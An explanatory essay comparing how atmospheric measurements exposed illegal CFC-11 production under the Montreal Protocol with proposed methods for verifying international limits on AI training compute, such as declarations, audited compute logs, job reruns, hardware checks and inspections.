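# What the CFC-11 violation teaches about detecting covert breaches of AI agreements

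## The CFC-11 violation and the AI limits it is compared with

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is an industrial gas that manufacturers once used in large cooling machines and to make insulating foam for buildings and refrigerators. Escaped gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and slowly reaches the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting substances, required CFC-11 production to end worldwide by 2010. From about 2013 to 2018, someone was making large amounts of CFC-11, much of it in eastern China, while countries reported almost no production. Air measurements exposed the breach, and emissions fell after it became public.

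An international limit on AI would invite the same kind of cheating. A government could sign, report that it was complying, and train a forbidden system in a building that no other party knew about. A company could train one without its own government knowing. The methods that exposed the CFC-11 makers, and those that failed to, are therefore worth studying, although hiding a computation is very different from hiding a gas.

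### The rules and the breach

NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a factsheet from the US agency for ocean and atmosphere research, summarises the rules. The treaty's member states, its parties, must report all the CFCs they produce to the Ozone Secretariat, an office of the UN Environment Programme. The ban covers only production for dispersive uses, such as foam, which let the gas escape into the air. Parties may still produce CFCs for other purposes, such as raw material for other chemicals, but they must report that production too. Reported production of CFC-11 should therefore have fallen to almost nothing after 2010, and it did. Parties reported less than 0.5 gigagrams (Gg, or thousand tonnes) a year worldwide, against a peak of about 350 Gg a year in the 1980s.

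The Protocol does not forbid emissions. Foams and cooling equipment still held roughly 1,000 Gg of old CFC-11, a stock that specialists call the bank, which leaks legally for decades. Scientists therefore had to detect emissions from illegal production on top of larger legal emissions, and they had to infer the production from the rise in emissions.

The case runs as follows, with the emission figures from Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, which the treaty's scientific panel produced at the parties' request:

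- **2010:** Production is to have ended everywhere.
- **2013:** Global emissions begin to rise, when they should have been falling.
- **2014–2016:** Emissions average 67 Gg a year, about 13 Gg above the average for 2002–2012.
- **May 2018:** Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues publish the finding in *Nature*.
- **Summer 2018:** The Environmental Investigation Agency, an NGO, reports that foam makers in China are using the gas.
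- **2019:** Emissions drop by about 18 Gg in a single year, back to the level of 2008–2012.

The violation did little damage to the ozone layer. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate the total excess up to 2019 at between 120 and 440 Gg, a wide range because the bank's leak rate is uncertain. They expect it to delay the global recovery of ozone by 0.4 to 1.3 years. The delay would have been longer if emissions had stayed high.

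### What an AI agreement might limit

Most proposals for limiting AI would regulate compute, the computing power needed to train or run an AI system. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives several reasons. Training the most capable models takes a great deal of compute, the hardware sits in large physical installations, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The board also warns that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings for other parties. A rule against dangerous capabilities would therefore be hard to check, whereas inspectors can at least count hardware.

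The limit that gets the most attention is on the size of a training run, measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. An agreement can state the threshold either as a total or as a speed.

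What counts towards the total is less settled than the unit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports a disagreement over whether to count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, or also the compute used later to refine the model and to run it in service. This difficulty never arose with CFC-11 under the Montreal Protocol, because a laboratory can test whether a sample contains the molecule.

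Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set a threshold. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

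| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | H100 chips to reach the ban in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 1,600 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none stated | 16,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 million |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 million |

The last column scales linearly from an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. A run a hundred times larger needs a hundred times as many chips or a hundred times as long, though real runs lose some efficiency as they grow. Because newer chips are faster, researchers measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts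 of power.

The loosest ban allows a thousand times as much compute as the strictest, and this difference matters a good deal for detection. At a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a violator willing to wait a full year would still need about 31,000 H100s, which would require a large industrial site. At 10^24 FLOP, a hundred H100-equivalents would exceed the limit in about sixteen weeks on the same scaling, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that many would fit inside a 12-metre container. Scher and colleagues knew that their limit was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, a run that nobody could lawfully repeat under their rule. They also forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the later refinement, on models that predate the agreement. Anyone can already download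 many of those models, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop people from improving them substantially.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute that a dangerous capability requires, so a compute threshold would also have to come down over time to keep covering the same danger. An earlier treaty draft by Miotti and Wasil has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. By contrast, the permitted amount of new CFC-11 production for foam stayed at zero.

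A second possible limit is on the compute that a party holds, regardless of how it is used. Two of the four proposals come close to this by capping processing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at 10^19 FLOP/s, or very roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets it at 10^20, or very roughly 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on ownership is comparatively simple to verify, because once the parties declare what they own, the verifier only has to make sure that no large undeclared cluster exists. That is the difficult part, and it is also where the reporting system for CFC-11 failed.

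An agreement could instead limit the share of compute used to develop AI, leaving the rest free for serving customers or running weather models. A violation might then happen inside a known data centre. To check the split, Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify the work that runs on their machines, or that some chips could be kept in fixed groups whose connections make them impractical for training. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. This research needs far less hardware than a frontier training run and should be even harder to observe from outside.

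### What is in force in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI compute or training is in force. Governments and companies have signed several documents this autumn, but none sets such a limit.

President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies will have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designers intended, and will try to keep their tools from breaking into other systems. On the same day Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, so American policy, if anything, favours increasing the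 amount of compute.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the United States or China. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, reports of serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promise to build ways to shut their models down, including during training. The text sets no limit on the size of a training run. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth. Two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

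Macron gave those numbers in a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader request. Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to the UN's own report, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but the call to begin discussions shows that the process is at an early stage. In September, he had already warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

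The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Comparing AI limits with the Montreal Protocol therefore means comparing a set of proposals with a treaty that has decades of practice behind it.

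### Which parts of the case to compare

No published study seems to compare the CFC-11 case with limits on AI compute in any detail. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) do draw on lessons from past cooperation to examine how far the two countries could verify each other's commitments. The specific parallels here are inferences from the separate literatures on ozone and AI, so they should be treated with caution.

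Four features of the case seem as if they might apply to AI agreements. One is the long delay between emissions rising in 2013 and the public learning of it in 2018. The ozone layer could withstand five years of cheating because the damage builds up slowly. But a forbidden training run might last a few months and leave the violator with a finished model, which is a file that can be copied.

The reports of almost no CFC-11 production were wrong for years, and nothing in them showed the error. An AI agreement would probably also begin with declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, the regime "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

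The air measurements pointed to a region but could not show what the gas was for. The Environmental Investigation Agency found that out through enquiries among foam makers. It is uncertain whether journalists, NGOs or employees could find out what a secret data centre is used for, since fewer people may know about it and they may face harsher penalties for talking.

The last feature is reputational pressure. Emissions returned to their old level within about a year of publication, which suggests that exposure can work even on a large state. How much of the fall it explains depends on what China did in response. The stakes were also lower than they are for AI. Foam makers had substitutes for CFC-11, while the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security. A government that sees AI this way may tolerate a good deal of embarrassment.

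All four AI limits differ from the CFC-11 ban in the evidence that a breach leaves. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years and spreads around the globe, so the evidence outlasted the violation, and NOAA could measure the gas at 12 remote sites without asking the country that released it. A training run leaves nothing comparable in the atmosphere. It draws electricity and gives off heat only while it lasts, and an outsider can't tell from either what the chips are computing. Satellite images can often reveal a large data centre, but most such buildings are lawful. If the forbidden run takes place inside a declared site, there may be no outward sign of it.

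The hardware may make up for part of this. AI chips last for years, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, so inspectors could count the chips there and later ask where they went.

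## Reports of zero, and how declarations about AI could be checked

Each party reports its production to the Ozone Secretariat in a yearly return, due by 30 September of the following year. The return also covers imports, exports, the amount destroyed and the amount used as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. The treaty limits two totals calculated from these figures. Production is the amount made, minus the amounts destroyed and used as feedstock. Consumption is production plus imports, minus exports. Neither total counts what foam makers and other buyers actually used, so a factory's purchases from an illegal supplier don't change either one.

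The world made 222,190 tonnes of CFCs in 2023, long after the ban, and 99.7% of that was for feedstock, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Parties therefore arrive at a production figure near zero by declaring almost all of a large output to be lawful feedstock and deducting it.

Hardly anyone outside the reporting government checks the figures. The treaty's Implementation Committee, ten parties that review compliance behind closed doors, examines a party's production only when that party reports exceeding its limit, so a violator would have to report itself to come under review. Outside experts review what countries submit under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but the Environmental Investigation Agency points out that the Montreal Protocol has no such step. The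 Secretariat also publishes the data by group of substances, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, so the public cannot look up one country's CFC-11 figures.

Governments can compare one country's exports with another's imports, but since 2019 at least 79 parties a year have failed to report where their imports came from. The comparison would in any case have revealed little about gas made and used in the same country. In a comment in *In Brief*, a note on atmospheric monitoring, Christina Theodoridi of NRDC, an American environmental group, said that governments do not always know what is happening inside their borders and that nobody could check their reports without air measurements. The problem persists with HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making a refrigerant. According to the Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC-23*, 2023 emissions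 inferred from air measurements exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes.

### Why China's figure stayed near zero

China's reports were backed by a fairly elaborate system of licensing, registration and inspection, described in Yang (2024), *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*. A company that wants to make, import or export an ozone-depleting substance needs a quota licence from the environment ministry, and it must register its production, sales, use and disposal with local, provincial and national offices. Local agencies inspect companies regularly and make unannounced visits. After China joined the Protocol in 1991, production became concentrated in about 50 companies, which officials inspected often.

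The illegal CFC-11 came from outside this system. All three production sites that the authorities later uncovered were small, underground operations. They sold to an industry of many small and medium-sized foam makers, and Yang argues that it would not have been cost-effective to police these buyers as strictly as the producers. The CFC-11 reached them already blended into "white agent", one of the liquids that go into polyurethane foam, so an inspector could find it only by testing a sample. Regulators had not expected anyone to return to CFC-11 and had neither the equipment nor the procedures to look for it. The law was also unclear until September 2019, when the ministry confirmed that its rule against producing without a permit covered substances that China had already phased out.

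What other countries should do depends on whether the government lied or did not know. If officials are ignorant, better instruments and training may be enough, and they have some reason to accept both. If they are lying, they can use their control over access to the sites to obstruct inspectors. The evidence mostly favours ignorance, at least in Beijing. In November 2018 China told the other parties that its monitoring system was "extremely weak", which was embarrassing to admit and fits Yang's account of the missing equipment. Its inspectors also had trouble finding the gas even when they looked for it. Between August and October 2018 they visited 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in the products of ten, and identified two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. Global emissions had been about 13,000 tonnes a year too high. Perhaps many of the makers had stopped or hidden their stock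 by then, since the story had been public for months. But the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* reports that more than 85% of the foam companies it surveyed had confirmed using the gas, and that China's enforcement data explained neither this nor the scale of the emissions.

Some evidence points the other way. In July 2018 the Chinese delegation denounced the agency's first report as "baseless accusations", although China's own investigators had cleared only nine of the 19 companies named and were still looking into nine others. But a government taken by surprise might react the same way. Yang presents no evidence that the ministry knew about the plants, and it is still unclear what local officials knew.

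### What a report of zero is worth

Reading China's figures more closely could not have shown the other parties whether anyone there was breaking the ban. Suppose that before a state's report arrives, they think there is a 10% chance of a breach, or odds of 1 to 9. How much the report should change those odds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving that report if there is a breach, divided by the probability of receiving it if there is none. A compliant state reports zero because it is true, a lying government reports zero to hide the breach, and an ignorant one reports zero because it believes the figure. The probability of reporting zero is close to 1 in all three cases, so the ratio is also about 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them at 1 to 9, and twenty more years of such reports would not change them.

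A declaration is still worth having, because it changes the value of other evidence. Suppose that an outside search under an AI agreement finds a large, previously unknown data centre. If states have no duty to declare their sites, this is weak evidence of a breach. Lawful data centres are common, so the search might find one in 60% of states that are cheating and 50% of states that are not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the chance of a breach from 10% to about 12%. Now suppose that the state has signed a declaration listing every large data centre on its territory, and this one is missing. A compliant state would produce such a finding only if the searchers had made a mistake, say in 2% of cases. The ratio becomes 60 divided by 2, or 30, which raises the chance of a breach from 10% to about 77%.

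These percentages are invented, but the effect does not depend on their exact size. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the searchers were wrong, which a visit could settle. Inspectors can prove the breach by confirming that the site exists, is large enough to count and was there when the state signed, whatever its chips were computing. Similarly, the owner of an unreported CFC plant could not excuse it under the Montreal Protocol by saying that the gas was for feedstock, because parties have to report feedstock production too.

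The treaty's procedures were poorly suited to using this advantage. The Implementation Committee had no established way to take up production that a party had not reported, and Yang notes that one party was alarmed that outsiders had caught the violation. After the breach, the parties adopted a decision, published by the Ozone Secretariat, asking for an overview of their procedures for reviewing compliance. Parties to an AI agreement would need to agree in advance that an undeclared site is itself a violation, and on which body would hear the case.

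A declaration also becomes harder to fake as it becomes more detailed. A report of zero is one number, but a state that falsifies a register of every chip and every large computing job has to make a great many entries consistent with each other and with anything an inspector can measure.

### Compute logs and their auditors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides checking AI declarations into parts. A verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place as described, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The verifier then has to account for the rest of the time on the chips in known data centres. Finally, the verifier has to rule out hidden data centres, which requires a search from outside.

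The most developed proposal for the record-keeping, from November 2026, covers companies rather than states. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that nearly any limit short of switching the chips off would need this verified reporting. For example, a rule that delays the use of a new model inside the company works only to the extent that the auditor knows what all the company's chips are doing.

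*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the procedure. The company logs every job in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), along with who started it, when, and on what type of chip. For research jobs, it keeps the code and datasets. For a model answering customers, it records which model ran and how much text it processed, and keeps the conversations unless the customer's contract forbids it. Staff then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose, partly with the help of AI. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the share of computing used for each purpose, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it classed as not advancing AI capabilities. An auditor verifies the result.

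Sorting work by purpose is the weak point, as it is with feedstock. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and they concede that the category is hard to define precisely. They also worry that a company could file false reports without its leadership deliberately lying, for example because staff conspired without the leadership's knowledge. The Chinese ministry faced the same problem on a larger scale. Their remedy is to publish the figures where misreporting carries penalties, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to something like financial disclosures. They expect that a chief executive who is liable for the figures will want to be quite sure they are correct.

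They judge that the basic procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that a more robust audit, which is still at the proposal stage, could reduce error to about 6% even under that pressure.

Whether a 6% error would be acceptable depends on the limit. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company with no slowdown puts 66% of its compute into capabilities research, and in another, a company that has slowed down puts in 20%. An error of six percentage points is small compared with that difference, but it could matter much more for a limit on the size of a training run. If the error means that 6% of a company's compute could be doing something other than what the company reports, then a company with a million H100-equivalents could use 60,000 of them for a forbidden run. On the simple scaling from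 16 chips and 10^22 FLOP a week, 60,000 H100s would pass the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, in under five hours, and 10^27 in about 27 weeks. Disclosures of this kind therefore suit a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, or a very high training-run threshold combined with frequent audits. For a low threshold, the verifier needs evidence about individual jobs.

### Checks on declared jobs and machines

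Researchers have proposed several ways to get such evidence. All require the inspected state's cooperation, and some are much more intrusive than others.

| Check | What it can establish | Access it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited compute logs | How a company divides its chip time | Internal records, code and staff | Proposal; needs no new hardware |
| Rerunning sample jobs | That a logged job was what the log describes | Code, data and models, inside a data centre that both sides trust | Research; the trusted data centre is still to be built |
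| Power measurements | That chips were idle, or roughly how hard they worked | Sensors inside the building | Research; signatures of different jobs are uncertain |
| Network measurements and limits | What chips exchanged, or that they could not exchange enough to train together | Devices on the cables, physical monitoring | Simple limits are close; full analysis is research |
| On-chip records | Which code ran on a chip | Security features that both sides trust | On some leading chips, with doubtful security against states |
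| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | A secure key on or beside each chip | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Inspectors | How many chips a site holds, and that they stay there | Entry to the site, cameras | Could begin almost at once |

**Rerunning samples.** A developer will not hand its code and models to a rival state, so the verifier has to check declarations without receiving either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) relies on cryptographic commitments. The developer runs its records through a mathematical function and gives the verifier the short string that results. The verifier cannot recover the records from the string, but can use it later to check whether the developer has produced the same records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the next step, in which the developer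 keeps the full evidence and the verifier later demands a random part of it. That part goes into a secure facility, which repeats the computation and releases only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

Rerunning a random sample of jobs avoids most of the computation needed to rerun them all. Suppose that 1% of the logged jobs, weighted by compute, are false, and that rerunning a false job always exposes it. The chance that 300 random samples are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean result is then about twenty times more likely from an honest developer than from this cheating one, so an initial 10% suspicion of cheating falls to about 0.5%, a far larger drop than a declaration alone could produce. But if only 0.1% of the log is false, the same 300 samples miss it almost three times in four. It is also optimistic to assume that a rerun always exposes a false job. AI chips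 can give slightly different numbers when they run the same job twice, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

Rerunning covers only the jobs in the log. To show that nothing is missing, a data centre must show that it had too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 269,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so it would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out such a run, and unexplained hours could add up from month to month. In one of Dean and Larsen's example disclosures, 7% of a company's compute is idle because chips are waiting as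 spares, are out of service or are newly installed. A verifier would want proof that those chips were idle.

Power sensors could help check declarations about AI, because a chip that draws hardly any power is not training anything. Identifying what a busy chip is doing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish one kind of job from another when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the verifier. They think it might work if the verifier first had temporary access to the code and could record power readings from known jobs. MIRI's *Summary*, the institute's plain-language account of their study, which it also published, says that indirect measurements are hard to make reliable against a determined adversary. Power readings are probably most useful as a check on the total amount of computing. If a log shows little computing in a month when the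 electricity meter recorded heavy use, the difference would need an explanation.

Training leaves a clearer pattern in the network than in the power supply. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large sets of corrections to it, called gradients, whereas a model that answers questions mostly sends out text. An inspector could attach devices to the cables and compare the traffic with the declared work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, engineers could add some versions of these devices to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and researchers still have to work out how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

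A blunter method is to limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. The group can serve text to customers but can't take part efficiently in a larger training run. The verifier needs physical access and continued monitoring but never sees any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough. This is one of the more attractive checks because the state has to reveal so little. Better methods for training across distant, poorly connected sites would weaken it.

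**On-chip records.** Some leading AI chips already have confidential computing, a set of features that keep data secret while it is in use and let an outsider confirm which code is running. If these features can be trusted, they offer a closer view of a chip's work than any other method. But two states with good reason to spy on each other may not trust them. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer cannot rule out that the maker added something. New on-chip features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer a separate secure processor fixed to each chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In MIRI's 2026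 summary, it is still a proposed design.

**Location checks.** A verifier can check a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from several servers whose positions are known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a reply within ten milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has not gone abroad, but not what it computes. Each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart say that current chips don't protect the key well enough against a capable state, which could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

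Inspectors can do much of this work without new technology. They can visit the declared data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to check that no chips leave. MIRI compares the arrangement to the START nuclear treaties and says that it could begin almost immediately. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for lessons in the methods that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear technology to military purposes. The obstacle to inspections is political, because states would have to let foreigners into buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. A chip count also shows only a site's capacity, so inspectors would still need logs and reruns to learn how the site used its chips.

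### Whether a few years would be enough

Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic of these researchers, even though they make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They still conclude that states could verify rules on computation in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. States would equip data centres with simple devices built only for verification, and would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre to run the sensitive checks. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, makes the case again for a wider audience, arguing that the new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states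 or firms to expose their secrets.

The argument's strengths are that the devices can use older, simpler chips, which both sides could make together or test thoroughly, and that the cryptography is mature. A state could also use two independent methods at once, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole scheme. The timing is less settled than the paper's conclusion suggests. According to the paper, a focused effort might produce devices outside the chip in as little as several months, but many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of using its network scheme on a large scale.

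Other researchers are more cautious about the technology and more hopeful about access. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research before they can be used, but that physical inspections could often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a plausible solution to every technical problem it identifies, but predicts that states could get around the checks on and beside the chips until much more research is done.

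All these estimates count from the start of a serious effort, and it is doubtful that one has begun. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop about verifying AI treaties that drew around 40 people, and says that work to build the field is only beginning. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records a larger meeting in May, where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed reruns, sensors and confidential computing. That is a respectable size for a research community, but a treaty would also need factories to make the devices and inspectors to install them.

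A more basic objection is that all these checks start from a list of declared compute. Lifland treats hidden compute as a separate task for the auditor, and Harack and colleagues look to satellites and intelligence agencies to catch states that leave sites off the list. Even with perfect instruments at the 50 licensed producers, China's inspectors might have confirmed every figure while the small plants went on making CFC-11.

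Checks on declared sites would probably achieve more for AI than they did for CFC-11. A cheat who can't use a declared data centre has to obtain thousands of advanced chips and run them elsewhere, which is much harder than setting up a small chemical plant. How much harder depends on which sites and chips the agreement covers. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could join many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each into one large training run, so inspectors may have to cover fairly small data centres too. Harack and colleagues add that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and that exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to carry out but leave a good deal of AI work outside it. Governments will still be tempted to exempt small sites, because there are so many and inspecting them all is expensive. China watched its foam makers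 less closely than its chemical producers for the same reason.

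## How air measurements revealed the violation

Inspectors could miss a small plant, but the CFC-11 it released ended up in air that scientists had been measuring for decades. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, NOAA began analysing weekly air samples from five sites between Alaska and the South Pole in 1977, ten years before the Montreal Protocol was signed.

### What changed in the air

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used measurements from 12 remote sites, the most northerly at Alert in Arctic Canada. About once a week, staff at each site fill a pair of flasks when the wind is blowing from a clean direction and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. There, gas chromatographs separate the gases by passing the air through a long, narrow tube that slows some more than others. One instrument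 then measures CFC-11 by how readily it captures electrons, and another by the mass of the fragments it breaks into. Six of the sites also have automatic instruments that analyse the air several times a day.

The team had three measurement systems, so it could check that a slowdown in one was not caused by a faulty instrument. One system had a detector problem in 2008 and 2009, and the team relied only on its later results. All three used reference gases that NOAA had mixed itself, so an error in those gases could have affected them all. But data from a second network with its own stations, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), soon supported the finding, as Rigby reported in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*.

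Between 2002 and 2012, the average concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year, where one ppt is one molecule of CFC-11 in a trillion molecules of air. This was already puzzling, because researchers had expected the decline to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 as the bank of old gas ran down. From mid-2015 to mid-2017, the concentration fell by only 1.0 ppt a year. All three systems recorded this slowdown, and none of the other long-lived gases the team examined showed such a large and lasting change.

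The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the two hemispheres also grew. Most CFC-11 enters the air north of the equator and takes about a year to cross it, so the north always has slightly more, and the gap widens when emissions rise. Between 1978 and 2016, the gap closely followed the team's estimates of global emissions. After 2012 it grew by about 50% on average, to a size NOAA had not seen for nearly twenty years. Chipperfield and colleagues put it at 1.8 ppt in 2012 and 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017.

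The third change was at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where some of the air that arrives in autumn has crossed eastern Asia. Factories in that region release large amounts of the refrigerant HCFC-22 and the solvent dichloromethane. Every autumn from 2009, samples with more of one of these gases also had more of the other. Until 2012, CFC-11 levels had little to do with either gas, but after that, samples with more of both also had more CFC-11. The team used weather records to trace the air in individual samples back 30 days and found that the more polluted samples had been more exposed to emissions from eastern Asia. Air from Japan was present in both clean and polluted samples, so Japan was a less likely source.

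The team used the ratios between the gases to make a crude estimate that China was emitting 30 to 40 Gg of CFC-11 a year, but they did not consider the estimate robust enough to identify the source. In slides for a talk the week after publication, Montzka and colleagues said the new emissions were probably coming from eastern Asia but that they did not yet know the exact location or country.

### From concentrations to emissions

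The stations measure how much CFC-11 is in the air, and scientists have to calculate how much people are emitting. Each year, the total in the atmosphere changes by the amount emitted minus the amount destroyed, nearly all of it by sunlight in the stratosphere. The simplest calculation treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box:

emissions = k × (rate of change of the concentration + concentration ÷ lifetime)

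The lifetime is the average time that a molecule survives. Montzka and colleagues used 57.5 years for their main estimate, so about 1/57.5 of the gas disappears each year. The factor k converts ppt into weight. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10^20 moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), so 1 ppt of CFC-11 is 1.8 × 10^8 moles. At 137 grams per mole, that weighs about 25 Gg. Chipperfield and colleagues give an example in which 100 Gg raises the concentration by 4.3 ppt, which implies about 23 Gg per ppt. The table below uses 24 Gg.

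The table uses a CFC-11 concentration of 247 ppt for 2002–2012, calculated from the yearly fall of 2.1 ppt, which was 0.85% of the total. For the later period it uses 231 ppt, slightly above the 229 ppt that Chipperfield and colleagues give for 2017.

| | 2002–2012 | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 247 ppt | 231 ppt |
| Destroyed each year (concentration ÷ 57.5) | 4.3 ppt | 4.0 ppt |
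| Measured fall each year | 2.1 ppt | 1.0 ppt |
| Replaced by emissions each year | 2.2 ppt | 3.0 ppt |
| One-box estimate of emissions (× 24) | 53 Gg a year | 72 Gg a year |
| Published estimate | 54 ± 3 Gg a year | 67 ± 3 Gg a year |

This rough check comes close to the published figure for the earlier period but is about 5 Gg too high for the later one. It therefore gives an increase of nearly 20 Gg a year, compared with the published 13 ± 5. Part of the mismatch arises because the fall of 1.0 ppt a year is for mid-2015 to mid-2017, whereas the published 67 Gg is an average for 2014–2016. With a fall of 1.1 ppt a year, which Chipperfield and colleagues give for 2014–2018, the result is 70 Gg.

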